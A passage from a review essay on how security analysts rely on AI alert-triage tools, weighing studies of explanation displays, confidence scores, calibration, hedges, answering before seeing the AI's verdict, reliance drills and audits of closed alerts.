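| Written rationale | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 | 62.7 | 18% |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 | 71.4 | 19% |
| Combined | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 | 77.9 | 23% |

These results don't show that any display helped people catch the AI's mistakes. No group worked without AI, and Rajhans reports neither how often the AI was right nor how well people did when it was wrong. If its recommendations were right 82% of the time, somebody who accepted all of them would have done as well as the people using the best display. The changed decisions don't show this either. Rajhans calls the 23% "justified", but the paper's definition includes every change, even from right to wrong.

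The "trust calibration" score is misleadingly named because it comes from a questionnaire about trust in automation, where a higher score means more trust. Calibrated trust would rise when the tool is right and fall when it is wrong, but a person who believed every wrong recommendation could still score 100. Rajhans reports that novices sometimes accepted written rationales uncritically, but gives no error rates for novices.

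The accuracy differences are also less certain than they look. Each percentage is based on 96 decisions, so the best and worst displays are about 17 decisions apart. Rajhans reports a very strong statistical result (F = 18.4), but with only four right-or-wrong answers per person for each display, ordinary variation would give a borderline value nearer 3. A value of 18.4 would require participants to have performed almost identically.

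### How explanations can make errors more convincing

Larger experiments outside security have examined the effects of correct and incorrect AI advice separately. For *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2020) recruited more than 1,500 people online. Some judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, and others answered logic questions from the US law school admission test. The researchers chose items on which the AI was about as accurate as people working alone, because if the AI had been much more accurate, people who blindly agreed with it would have seemed to be working well with it.

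Everyone who had AI help saw the AI's answer and stated confidence, and some also saw an explanation. The explanations did not significantly improve accuracy in any of the three tasks. On beer reviews and logic questions, people who saw an explanation supporting the AI's answer did better when that answer was right and worse when it was wrong. Explanations by human experts worked no better overall than the AI's.

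This happens because such an explanation gives reasons for only one answer. A reader who wants to reject that answer has to find the opposing reasons alone, which may be as much work as answering the question without help. Bansal and colleagues analysed comments from people who had seen explanations, and only 17 of them, about 5%, described using the explanations to check the AI's reasoning.

Book reviews were an exception, where the explanations raised accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could recognise the AI's mistakes on those reviews unaided, and seeing such obvious errors may have made them more cautious.

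*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment in which the AI's advice was right 75% of the time, found the same general shift towards agreement. With the richest display, people followed 77.4% of the right advice, up from 67.8% with the simplest, and rejected 35.4% of the wrong advice, down from 43.8%. Their overall accuracy rose from about 62% to 67% because most of the advice was right, but they would have reached 75% by accepting all of it.

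A partial replication of Bansal's experiment produced results more favourable to explanations. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) reused the expert explanations for law school questions and added new ones written by ChatGPT-5. The AI's answers were right on six questions out of ten.

| What people saw | Followed a right answer | Corrected a wrong answer |
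|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Answer and expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Answer and AI explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% |

Here the AI explanations improved both figures, so people were not just agreeing with the AI more often. They still left more than half of the wrong answers uncorrected. On visual puzzles, people who saw AI explanations corrected only 16.2% of wrong answers, the lowest share for any display, though the differences between displays were not statistically significant. The results probably differ because readers can check a verbal argument against the question line by line, but have to translate an explanation of a puzzle into shapes to check it. Each group had only 20 people. Cohen and colleagues give identical test statistics for corrected errors and overall accuracy on the law questions, which suggests a copying mistake.

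In another of their experiments, 27 people saw the AI's answer to each puzzle first and the explanation afterwards. Their accuracy rose from 37% to 50% when they saw the answer. When they then saw the explanation, their confidence rose but their accuracy did not improve. An analyst may therefore feel surer after reading an explanation without being any more likely to be right.

Arguments against the AI's verdict may help. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked people to judge AI answers to science and mathematics problems that were too hard for them to solve. Half the answers were wrong. The acceptance rates below for wrong answers are calculated from the paper's accuracy figures.

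| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% |
| Answer and arguments for it | 75% | 58% |
| Answer and arguments on both sides | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided version improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures are less clear, since people who read the model's full reasoning were just as accurate overall (60.4%). With 25 people in each group, the improvement of about seven points over seeing only the answer could also be due to chance. The idea still suits triage, because an argument against the "harmless" verdict on the clerk's login would have to mention the unknown device and the new mailbox rule, and the analyst could check both.

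### When checking is cheap

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people accept wrong advice when checking it seems more trouble than it is worth. They tested this in five experiments with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Its explanation was a path to that exit, which went through a wall when the suggestion was wrong.

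Drawing the path on the maze led people to accept fewer wrong answers in the hardest mazes but made no clear difference in easier ones, which they could solve without much help. A list of directions ("left, up, right") gave the same information but took much more effort to follow, and it did not help even in the hardest mazes. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the bonus for each correct maze was 50 cents instead of one cent.

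In one version the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. A SOC tool could rarely mark its own errors this way, because if it could detect them, it could correct the verdict. It could, however, highlight conflicting records, such as the login abroad and the record placing the clerk's phone at home seven minutes earlier.

A drawn path works well because people can check it without solving the maze. In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) think this explains most of the mixed results in the field. Of the 29 earlier results they list, five involved explanations that let people verify the answer, and in all five, people and AI together did better than either alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three the explanation may have added nothing. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided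 which explanations counted as verifiable after the results were known.

Their argument suggests that "harmless" verdicts are harder to check than "malicious" ones. A single record, such as a mailbox rule the clerk did not create, can establish that an intruder got in, but no single record can rule out every possible attack. A "harmless" verdict is easier to check if it names a particular innocent explanation than if it reports only "no signs of compromise", because the analyst can verify that explanation, for instance by asking whether the clerk is travelling.

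Where the evidence appears also matters. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that people relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with sources. But Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, in *Show me the evidence* (2026), cite earlier studies in which only 10% to 28% of people opened links. In their own fact-checking experiment, 208 people could open two documents in the same window as the AI's verdict, and all but three opened at least one.

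In an experiment by Warren and colleagues, a written explanation made participants less likely to open all the evidence. They did so 83% of the time without an explanation and 55% to 57% of the time with one. Even so, they were not significantly more likely to use wrong predictions, which they did 32% to 39% of the time in every group. Perhaps one document was often enough to check a prediction. Everyone had access to the evidence, so the experiment can't show how much the evidence itself helped.

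Making AI advice easier to check may not be enough in a team whose members copy each other's habits. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) describes a computer simulation in which easier checking did not by itself reduce the harm from wrong advice, because people still followed colleagues who used the AI without checking it. Letting people see that others were checking did reduce the harm. This is a prediction from a simplified model, but a SOC could test it by recording on each ticket which evidence the analyst had opened.

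### Whether more evidence means more fatigue

Evidence takes time to read, and analysts already have too much to get through. A display that helps people catch errors on ten alerts might wear them out over two hundred.

In Rajhans's trial, participants took only 2.4 seconds longer per alert with the combined display than with a written rationale alone. Over 100 alerts, that would add four minutes and yield about 11 more correct decisions, if the results held up. Participants reported a larger difference in mental workload, rating counterfactuals at 58.3 out of 100 and the confidence display at 37.5. But they spent only about five minutes on all 16 alerts, so these ratings can't show how demanding either display would be at the end of a shift.

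Whether evidence adds work also depends on what it replaces. Reading three log lines is more work than reading the word "harmless" but much less than finding those lines in three separate systems. At the university centre, analysts spent most of their time collecting and copying information and little of it on judgement. The assistant's most frequent user there closed tickets in a median of 9.9 minutes, compared with their own estimate of 10 to 20 minutes without it. Another took 7.6 minutes, against an estimate of 15. A third took 20.6 minutes, against estimates of 8 for routine tickets and 20 to 30 for complex ones. The estimates are guesses, and the measured times include interruptions.

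Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, in *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, timed work on the same eight tickets by hand and with an AI assistant, and report a time saving of about 40%. Each researcher handled every assigned ticket twice, so the second attempt benefited from the first. The assistant appeared to save 56% of the time when the manual attempt came first, but only 4% when the manual attempt came second. The first attempts alone give a fairer comparison, averaging 15.9 minutes by hand and 10.0 with the assistant, a saving of 37%. However, each of these averages covers only four tickets, and the tickets differed between the two methods.

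A tool can also reduce the load by selecting evidence. *ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that suggests which records to look at and shows how they count for and against each type of attack, without giving a verdict. With it, 13 people who were not security analysts classified alerts 21.1% more accurately and 24% faster. A version that exchanged suggestions with the user over several rounds had mixed results. The assistant learned which records to suggest from simulated analysts, so it may leave out records that a real investigator would need, and a busy user is unlikely to look for them.

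Analysts may also stop using the evidence once they trust the tool. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022), a professional fraud analyst double-checked the explanations but expected to get faster as trust in them grew. Some of that speed would come from practice, but some would probably come from checking less.

Checking less can be reasonable when a tool is rarely wrong. Suppose an analyst spends 30 seconds on the evidence for each "harmless" verdict and catches every error. If one verdict in 1,000 is wrong, the analyst reads for more than eight hours to catch each error. If one in 37 is wrong, as Bono's figures imply for an 80%-accurate phishing agent on Microsoft's mail, catching each error takes about 18 minutes.

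## Tests of confidence scores, ranges and other displays of uncertainty

When a tool is rarely wrong, analysts who read the evidence behind every verdict spend hours for each error they catch. They could save most of that time by checking only the doubtful verdicts, if the tool showed them which ones they were. Many products display a confidence score for this purpose. Researchers have tested such scores, and hedges such as "I'm not sure", mostly on members of the public. These often changed how people treated the AI's answers, but in the main experiments people did not make better decisions.

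### One login, four displays

Suppose the tool labels the clerk's 03:12 login malicious. The security software on the clerk's laptop stopped reporting last week, so the tool has no endpoint data (records of what has been running on the laptop). It could show the uncertainty in several ways.

| Display | Example | What the analyst might do next |
|---|---|---|
| Point score | "92% malicious" | Lock the account and escalate |
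| Range | "60 to 97% malicious" | Look for more evidence, without knowing where |
| Verbal hedge | "Probably malicious" | Depends on what "probably" means to the analyst |
| Statement of what the tool could not check | "No endpoint data" | Get the laptop's records, or phone the clerk |

A display of "60 to 97%, no endpoint data" gives the analyst more reason to examine the laptop before acting than "92% malicious" does. The range shows how much the score could change, and the note shows which missing records might change it.

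The missing records are worth waiting for only if they could affect what the analyst does. If the centre locks accounts whenever an attack is more likely than not, the analyst should lock this one immediately, because even 60% is high enough. If the centre wipes laptops only above 95%, the analyst should get the records before deciding whether to wipe this one.

### Measuring calibration

A score of 92% is useful as a probability only if about 92% of alerts with that score turn out to be attacks. The usual test is a reliability diagram. Researchers take past alerts whose true cause they know, group them by score, and plot each group's actual share of attacks against its average score. If the tool is perfectly calibrated, every point falls on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal mean the tool overstates the chance of an attack. Here is an invented example with 1,000 alerts.

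| Score | Alerts | Average score | Real attacks | Actual share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 900 | 3% | 18 | 2% | 1 point |
| Middle | 60 | 50% | 12 | 20% | 30 points |
| High | 40 | 92% | 24 | 60% | 32 points |

A common summary, the expected calibration error, averages the gaps, weighted by the number of alerts in each group:

0.90 × 1 + 0.06 × 30 + 0.04 × 32 ≈ 4 points.

The average error is four points, but the scores most likely to make an analyst act are wrong by 32 points. The low group dominates the average because most alerts are harmless. The high group is also small, so its true share of attacks could be anywhere from about 45% to 74%. In a working centre, the low group is hard to check because nobody investigates most of the alerts that a tool scores low and closes.

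Calibration also depends on which alerts the researchers group together. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, define a calibrated score as

f(x) = P(attack | Φ(x)),

where Φ(x) is the group that alert x belongs to. Suppose a tool gives 100 email alerts and 100 login alerts a score of 80%, and 95 of the email alerts and 65 of the login alerts are real. The score is perfectly calibrated for the 200 alerts together but 15 points off for each type. An analyst who handles only logins would be working with a badly calibrated tool.

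### What a range is a range of

An alert either comes from an attack or it doesn't, so a range such as "60 to 97%" describes uncertainty about the score. Such a range can have several meanings, and an analyst who sees only the range has to guess which one applies.

The range may be wide because the tool has data on few similar cases. If 11 of 12 similar alerts were attacks, the share is 92%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 65% to 99%. With 1,100 attacks in 1,200 alerts, the share is the same, but the interval runs from about 90% to 93%. Inspecting the clerk's laptop would not narrow this kind of range much, because it would not add past cases.

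Alternatively, the range may show where the score could end up once the missing data arrives. Suppose it would fall to 60% if the laptop's records looked clean and rise to 97% if they showed an intruder's tools. Today's 92% must then be the average of the two, weighted by how likely each result is. If q is the chance that the records show an intruder's tools,

0.97q + 0.60(1 − q) = 0.92,

so q is about 0.86. This range tells the analyst exactly what checking the laptop could achieve.

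A range may also be the spread of answers from several versions of a model. If they were all trained on the same data, close agreement between them is only weak evidence that the answer is right, because they may make the same mistakes.

Conformal prediction produces a set of possible answers that includes the right one at a guaranteed rate, as long as new cases resemble the old ones. For an alert, the set could be "malicious", "harmless" or both. A 95% guarantee means that the set includes the right answer for at least 95% of alerts on average. If only one alert in 10,000 is real, a tool could meet that guarantee by always answering "harmless", so a SOC would need a guarantee that holds separately for real attacks. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) warns that researchers still know little about how people use these sets.

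### Trusting the AI at the right times

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested well-calibrated point scores. They asked 72 people online to predict from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made 40 predictions, each time answering first and then choosing between their own answer and the AI's. Half the participants saw a message that the model was right "N times out of 10" on similar people.

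The scores changed behaviour as intended. People who saw them chose the AI's answer more often when its confidence was above 80%, while people without scores relied on it about equally at every confidence level. But the scores did not significantly improve the accuracy of the final answers.

Zhang and colleagues attribute their result to people and the AI finding the same cases hard. Participants working alone were right 65% of the time and the AI 75%, and the AI was more accurate at every level of confidence. A low score correctly signalled that the AI might be wrong, but people's own answers were no better. When the AI was very confident, people usually agreed with it already, so the score could change few of their answers.

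Half of Zhang's participants were also told that the model had not seen an important fact, the person's marital status. This made little difference, perhaps because knowing it gave people hardly any advantage over the model, since the model was 83% accurate without it and 84% with it. A SOC analyst can have a much bigger advantage, because if the score for the clerk's login is low, the analyst can phone the clerk. Confidence scores may therefore help more in triage than they did in Zhang's study, provided that analysts use them to decide which alerts to investigate.

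Better calibration of confidence scores doesn't reliably help people. Nalisnick and colleagues describe one study in which scores helped whether or not they were calibrated, and another in which people tended to do better with skewed scores. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes a study, possibly the second of these, in which overstating the AI's confidence made people more accurate. Overstated confidence can help when people give good advice too little weight, but in a SOC it would also make wrong "harmless" verdicts more persuasive.

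Nalisnick and colleagues cite a possible reason why ordinary calibration falls short. A person may know something the AI doesn't, so a score should be right both when the person is sure and when they are not. Suppose half of the logins scored at 80% belong to people the analyst knows are travelling. The score may be right on average but far too high for the travellers and too low for everyone else.

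### How finely to mark uncertainty

A language model's confidence can vary between claims in the same answer. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested how finely to mark this variation. They randomly assigned 192 Americans, nearly all with degrees and none with medical jobs, to four groups of 48. Everyone answered the same eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions using prepared answers from a language model, four of which were right and four wrong. Participants could also open links in the answers or search the web.

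The first group saw no display of uncertainty. The second saw a bar with a single score for the whole answer. The third saw a diagram of the model's reasoning with a score for each step, and the fourth saw the answer with uncertain words shaded red.

| Uncertainty shown for | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% | 52% | 65.7% |
| The whole answer | 77% | 55% | 61.7% |
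| Each reasoning step | 82% | 52% | 64.6% |
| Individual words | 89% | 57% | 64.8% |

No display significantly improved accuracy. Shading individual words made people agree with the AI more often (73%, compared with 67% without any display), and the increase was about as large when the AI was wrong as when it was right.

Scores for each step reduced checking. People who saw them opened links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group without scores, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. They agreed with the AI no more often and felt less sure of their own answers. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people treated the diagram as a substitute for outside checks. The link figures may be unreliable, because the paper elsewhere gives this group's rates as 12% on right answers and 20% on wrong ones, which cannot average 32%.

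The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of fineness, because the displays also differed in appearance and in how the researchers obtained the scores. The diagram itself may have discouraged checking. The scores may also have been uninformative. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately left them uncalibrated, to reflect current models, and chose questions with a balance of high and low uncertainty. If that balance held among both the right and the wrong answers, the scores could not have helped people tell them apart or improved accuracy.

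Zhang's participants had good scores but no way to investigate further, while Villavicencio's could investigate but had doubtful scores and questions that many found hard even after searching. An analyst with a well-calibrated score and quick access to the relevant logs would be better placed than either group. The two experiments therefore don't show that uncertainty displays are useless in a SOC, but they don't directly support them either. The step-by-step result also suggests that tools showing a neat list of checks with a score beside each one could mislead analysts, who may take the list as proof that somebody has already checked.

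### Verbal hedges

A language model's output can also show uncertainty in words. Villavicencio and colleagues describe an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2024) in which "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on wrong answers. An impersonal version, "there is an uncertainty, but...", worked less well.

Hedges and scores had only small effects in a much larger experiment, reported in *When Should I Trust This?* Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American adults one chatbot answer each, about gardening, physics or medicine. Some saw a high- or low-confidence label, some a percentage (85% or 30%), and some a list of sources with confident or hedged wording. Others saw sources alone or no indicator.

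A sign of high confidence raised the perceived accuracy of an answer from 3.62 to 3.77 on a five-point scale, and so did the answer being right, so people judged a confident wrong answer about as favourably as a hesitant right one. Trust changed far more once they learned whether the answer was right, and it fell further among those who had seen a sign of high confidence. An analyst who closes an alert on a wrong "harmless" verdict may never learn that it was wrong. The experiment measured impressions, so it doesn't show how many people would have acted on a wrong answer.

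Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight people, who disagreed about what a confidence percentage meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that matched its source. One assumed that high confidence meant the AI had already verified the answer and it needed no checking. An analyst who read "92%" that way would not check the answer, even though the score should prompt them to.

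Words such as "unlikely" are even more open to interpretation. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) compares language models with 20 earlier studies of the numbers people attach to such words. Most models translated consistently between words and numbers, but a few did no better than chance. A centre could reduce this confusion by giving each word a fixed numerical range and showing it beside the word.

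Models' hedges are also an unreliable guide to which answers are wrong. In the tests reported in *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 64% of hedged answers were wrong, compared with 40% of unhedged ones. But 75% of the wrong answers had no hedge, so someone who checked only the hedged answers would have missed them.

### Stating what the tool could not check

A plain statement such as "no endpoint data" doesn't require the model to estimate its own reliability. It also prevents the common mistake of treating missing evidence as evidence that nothing happened. A search of a laptop's records may return nothing because the laptop was idle, the tool searched for the wrong name, or the records never arrived.

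AI agents often dismiss real attacks when they find no records of surrounding activity. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* describes a test of five ways of organising a language model's investigation on 1,247 alerts. When searches for surrounding activity returned nothing, four of the five dismissed at least 88% of the alerts that came from attacks. The researchers then built a system that requires stronger evidence before closing an alert and can order more searches when something important is missing. It missed 3.1% of attack alerts, compared with at least 40.4% for the other five. The researchers changed the whole design, so the improvement can't be attributed to the handling of missing records alone. Two detection rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts, which makes the result hard to generalise.

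The statement of which searches failed should come from the software that runs them, since it can record the failures. Language models do not reliably report missing information. In *Wrong with Confidence*, models gave 471 answers to questions that lacked necessary context, and only 27 of those answers (6%) mentioned the gap or stated what the model had assumed.

*Calibrated Trust in AI for Security Operations* (2025), a proposal without an experiment, recommends separate labels for missing data, unfamiliar cases and conflicting signals. This is sensible because each problem calls for a different response. The analyst should find the records when data is missing, distrust the score when the case is unfamiliar, and compare the evidence when signals conflict.

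### A simulation with no analysts

In a simulation without human analysts, Chowdhury and Tanvir's "aligned" display cut missed attacks from 23,693 to 2,286 with one detection model, the most impressive figures for an uncertainty display in security. The simulated users of each display escalated every alert above a fixed score.

| Display | Rule for escalating | Missed attacks | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
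| Baseline: verdict only | Raw score of at least 0.5 | 23,693 | 12,959 |
| "Misaligned": raw score | Raw score of at least 0.7 | 32,490 | 9,285 |
| "Aligned": calibrated score, uncertainty label and recommendation | Calibrated score of at least 0.091, or "high uncertainty" | 2,286 | 20,396 |

The threshold of 0.091 follows from the assumption that a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm. Lowering a threshold from 0.5 to 0.091 will normally catch more attacks and raise more false alarms, whatever the dashboard displays. Chowdhury and Tanvir also calibrated the scores. With calibrated scores, their chart shows the weighted total of errors rising rapidly as the threshold rises, which suggests that the low threshold matters a great deal. They give no results for uncalibrated scores at 0.091, so it is unclear what difference calibration made.

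The uncertainty label made no difference. Simulated users escalated any alert with the label, which marked calibrated scores from 0.45 to 0.55, but those scores were already far above the escalation threshold of 0.091. To affect a decision, the label would have to cover scores just below the threshold, such as those from 0.05 to 0.09.

The "misaligned" result also rests on Chowdhury and Tanvir's assumption that people who see raw scores would wait for a score of 0.7 before escalating. Waiting for 0.7 missed more attacks with one detection model, but with the other, misses rose only from 27,400 to 27,509 and the total cost fell slightly.

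The trade-off looks attractive partly because attacks were common in the test data. The aligned rule caught 21,407 more attacks than the baseline but raised 7,437 more false alarms. If attacks had been a thousand times rarer and the error rates had stayed the same, it would have caught only about 21 more attacks, with about the same number of extra false alarms. Even if a missed attack counted as ten times as bad as a false alarm, the extra false alarms would then far outweigh the benefit.

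Chowdhury and Tanvir planned a trial with 25 students and 15 practitioners but have not run it. Their aligned display would also give participants a recommendation, so the trial could not show whether the uncertainty information itself helped.

### How uncertainty displays fail

Some confidence scores don't help distinguish good answers from bad ones. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a study in which language models reported an average confidence of 94%, regardless of the quality of their explanations. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* describes small triage models that stated a confidence of 0.9 on every answer because every training example had that score. A safety rule allowed the models to close an alert only if their confidence was 0.9 or above, so it never prevented them from closing one.

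Calibration can also worsen while a tool still ranks files accurately, so a centre that monitors only the ranking would not notice. In the same study, a malware classifier ranked files almost perfectly for eleven months after its training data ended, but the cut-off that should have flagged 0.1% of harmless files flagged 0.35% in one month and 0.62% in another.

New kinds of activity are even harder to score accurately. Another classifier gave a score above 0.999 to 18% of the harmless files that came from a set of programming tools missing from its training data. A very low score for an unfamiliar attack would do more harm. A range may not help, because a method that learned from the same data can produce a narrow range around a wrong score.

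Analysts may also ignore the display. In Rajhans's trial, accuracy was lowest with the confidence display alone, and 42% of participants said they glanced at the display but rarely looked at the details. A range takes more thought than a single number, and a hurried analyst may read only the midpoint.

Uncertainty labels can become another set of alerts to check. Suppose a tool closes 9,900 alerts a day and marks 5% of them "uncertain". Checking those 495 alerts at five minutes each would take about 41 hours of work a day. If only five were real attacks, 99% of the labelled alerts would be false alarms, and analysts would soon learn to skip the labels. Missing-data labels are especially repetitive, because one laptop that stops reporting adds the same label to every alert about it. A centre could instead raise a single notice about the laptop and keep the label for alerts where the missing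 records could change the decision.

### The test nobody has run

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested confidence ranges on working analysts who receive wrong AI verdicts. Rajhans's trial included 12 analysts, but the display showed bars and colours without ranges, and the results don't separate right recommendations from wrong ones. Rajhans still recommends displaying ranges, along with notes about sparse data. Rajhans also attributes hasty decisions to "high risk" and "low risk" labels, although the trial deliberately left such labels out.

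Bono's phishing trial showed analysts wrong verdicts with short explanations instead of uncertainty ranges. Singh and colleagues tested confidence cut-offs for their assistant, ContextBuddy, but used simulated analysts rather than real ones.

Researchers could use Bono's method to answer the question by showing one group wrong "harmless" verdicts with a point score and another group the same verdicts with a range and a note of what was missing. In Bono's informed group, 46% of analysts missed the attack that the agent had called harmless. If the range and note cut that to 30% and each analyst saw one such verdict, the trial would need about 145 analysts in each group, compared with the 56 in Bono's informed group, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

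## Changes to the order of work, checking and training

Displays of evidence and uncertainty help only if analysts look at them, and analysts in a hurry can skip them. A centre can also change its procedures, for instance by making analysts decide before they see the AI's verdict, testing them with planted errors, or having someone recheck closed alerts. The best tests of several of these measures come from medicine and other fields outside security.

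### Deciding before seeing the verdict

Under this procedure, the ticket for the clerk's 03:12 login would open with the records and no verdict. The analyst would choose "close" or "escalate" before seeing the AI's verdict that the login is harmless. An analyst who had chosen "escalate" because of the unknown device would then have to resolve the disagreement, but might never have looked at the device if the verdict had come first. Psychologists call features that interrupt quick acceptance cognitive forcing functions.

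Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three designs that change when people see an AI's suggestion. Participants recruited online looked at photographs of meals and chose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI that picked the right one 75% of the time. One design made people answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, one showed the suggestion only on request, and one made them wait 30 seconds for it. Other participants either saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately or had no AI.

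| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

Forcing made people less likely to follow wrong suggestions, but they still did much worse than people without AI on meals where the AI was wrong. Overall accuracy barely changed, because forcing seems to have made people slightly less accurate on meals where the AI was right (about 67% with forcing and 72% without it, inferred from the table).

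On these rough figures, forcing produces 19 more right answers for every 100 wrong suggestions and five fewer for every 100 right ones. If all errors were equally harmful, forcing would reduce total harm only when the AI was wrong more than about one time in five. If following a wrong suggestion did ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the threshold would fall to about one time in 40.

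The results combine all three designs, so they don't isolate the effect of answering first. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex and liked them slightly less, though the difference in liking was significant only among people who enjoy effortful thinking, who also benefited most. Across the whole experiment, people caught the AI's errors best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a centre that chooses a dashboard based on analysts' preferences may end up with one that helps them catch fewer errors.

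A newer experiment, *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026), tested the effect of answering first on its own. In 12 classroom scenarios, 240 trainee teachers chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. Two-thirds of them received AI recommendations, half of which contained a deliberate error. When the recommendation was misleading, those who judged first gave the right answer 53.5% of the time, compared with 37.3% for those who saw the recommendation first. When it was good, the figures were 65.2% for those who judged first and 66.2% for those who saw it first. That difference was not significant, but the experiment was too small to rule out that judging first lowered accuracy by around 10 percentage points.

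Answering first may not help when the AI is better than its users. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested 70 doctors, who saw a language model's diagnosis either before or after making their own. Average scores were 85% with the AI first and 82% with the AI second, not a significant difference. However, the AI-first group scored 8.9% better on the final diagnosis and next steps. When doctors answered first, the AI also received their answers, and the transcripts suggested that these influenced its diagnosis even though it was instructed to analyse the case independently. A SOC that has analysts answer first should therefore hide those answers from the AI.

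*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study (n = 373) in which three forcing designs did not reduce bias from AI recommendations in judgements about whether psychiatric patients would become violent.

Another option is to withhold only the verdicts that are likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested an ideal version on clinicians, in which the AI replaced every wrong prediction with a message deferring to them. This reduced harm from automation bias overall but increased false negatives, which in a SOC would be missed attacks. A real tool can't identify which of its verdicts are wrong, so it would have to withhold those with low confidence scores.

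### The time cost in a busy queue

Estimates of the extra time vary. In the radiology experiment in *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Wilson and Fisher, 2022), recording a provisional decision did not lengthen the task. In Everett's study, doctors took 688 seconds per case when they answered first and 631 when the AI went first. This 57-second difference was not significant, but it grew to 92 seconds when the researchers excluded doctors who had not followed the instructions.

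Those differences are increases of 9% and 15%. For an analyst who spends five minutes on each of 100 alerts a day, the same increases would add 45 to 75 minutes of daily work.

This assumes that the analyst already investigates each alert. An analyst who normally reads the verdict and closes the alert after 30 seconds would need another four and a half minutes to form an independent judgement, or seven and a half hours for 100 alerts. Centres where analysts check least would therefore need the most extra time. They could require a first judgement on one alert in ten, chosen at random, which would add 45 minutes a day.

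Even a small sample would let a centre measure how often the AI's advice leads analysts to change a right answer to a wrong one. In Yan's experiment, people who judged first did this in 10.3% of the cases where the advice was misleading.

### Reliance drills

A SOC can also plant wrong AI verdicts and count how many analysts notice. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) calls this a reliance drill and compares it to the fake scam emails that companies send to test their staff. A SOC could replay the records of an old attack with new dates and attach a "harmless" verdict. Analysts pass if they escalate the alert. If they try to close it, the system displays a notice that it was a drill, and somebody goes through the case with them.

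Hunter and colleagues suggest planting an error in perhaps one in a thousand of the emails that AI drafts for doctors. At that rate, an analyst who handles 100 verdicts a day would face about 25 drills a year. If the analyst failed 12 of them, the true failure rate could be from about 30% to 67%. A team of ten would face 250 drills, enough to estimate the team's failure rate to within about six percentage points. Drills are therefore much better for assessing a team than for ranking its members.

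Drills measure what people do, which surveys about trust cannot. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, define overreliance as an action rather than an attitude. But a failed drill doesn't prove that the AI's verdict caused the mistake. Hunter and colleagues count people as over-reliant only if they would have done better without the AI, and some analysts in Bono's phishing trial missed the planted attack without seeing any verdict. A centre could check this by giving the same case to other analysts with the verdict hidden and comparing the failure rates.

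Analysts may learn to recognise the drills, and can do so more easily than most employees because noticing odd records is their job. They might see that a replayed attack involves a computer the company has since scrapped, or that it left no trace in the other logs. They may also warn each other. The pass rate would then rise even if analysts accepted just as many of the AI's real errors. If analysts do much better on reused drills than on new ones, they have probably learned to spot the tests.

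Hunter and colleagues warn of other side effects. People may become anxious about being tricked, reject good advice, or switch to AI tools that their employer doesn't monitor. The drills can also cause real harm if somebody acts on the false advice, so the most dangerous ones belong in a training environment. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* describes an experiment in which clinicians in a simulated ward received unsafe treatment recommendations. The researchers recorded whether they rejected the advice or asked for senior help when appropriate. A SOC drill should similarly count passing a doubtful case to Tier 2 as a success.

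Whether drills reduce over-reliance is still unknown. Hunter and colleagues outline a trial with about 150 medical students but have not run it.

### Auditing closed alerts

Drills test analysts, but they reveal nothing about alerts that the AI closes unread. The usual way to check those is to investigate a random sample. Suppose a tool closes 10,000 alerts, a centre checks 300 of them, and none turns out to be an attack. If a share p of all closures were missed attacks, the chance of finding none in the sample would be about (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

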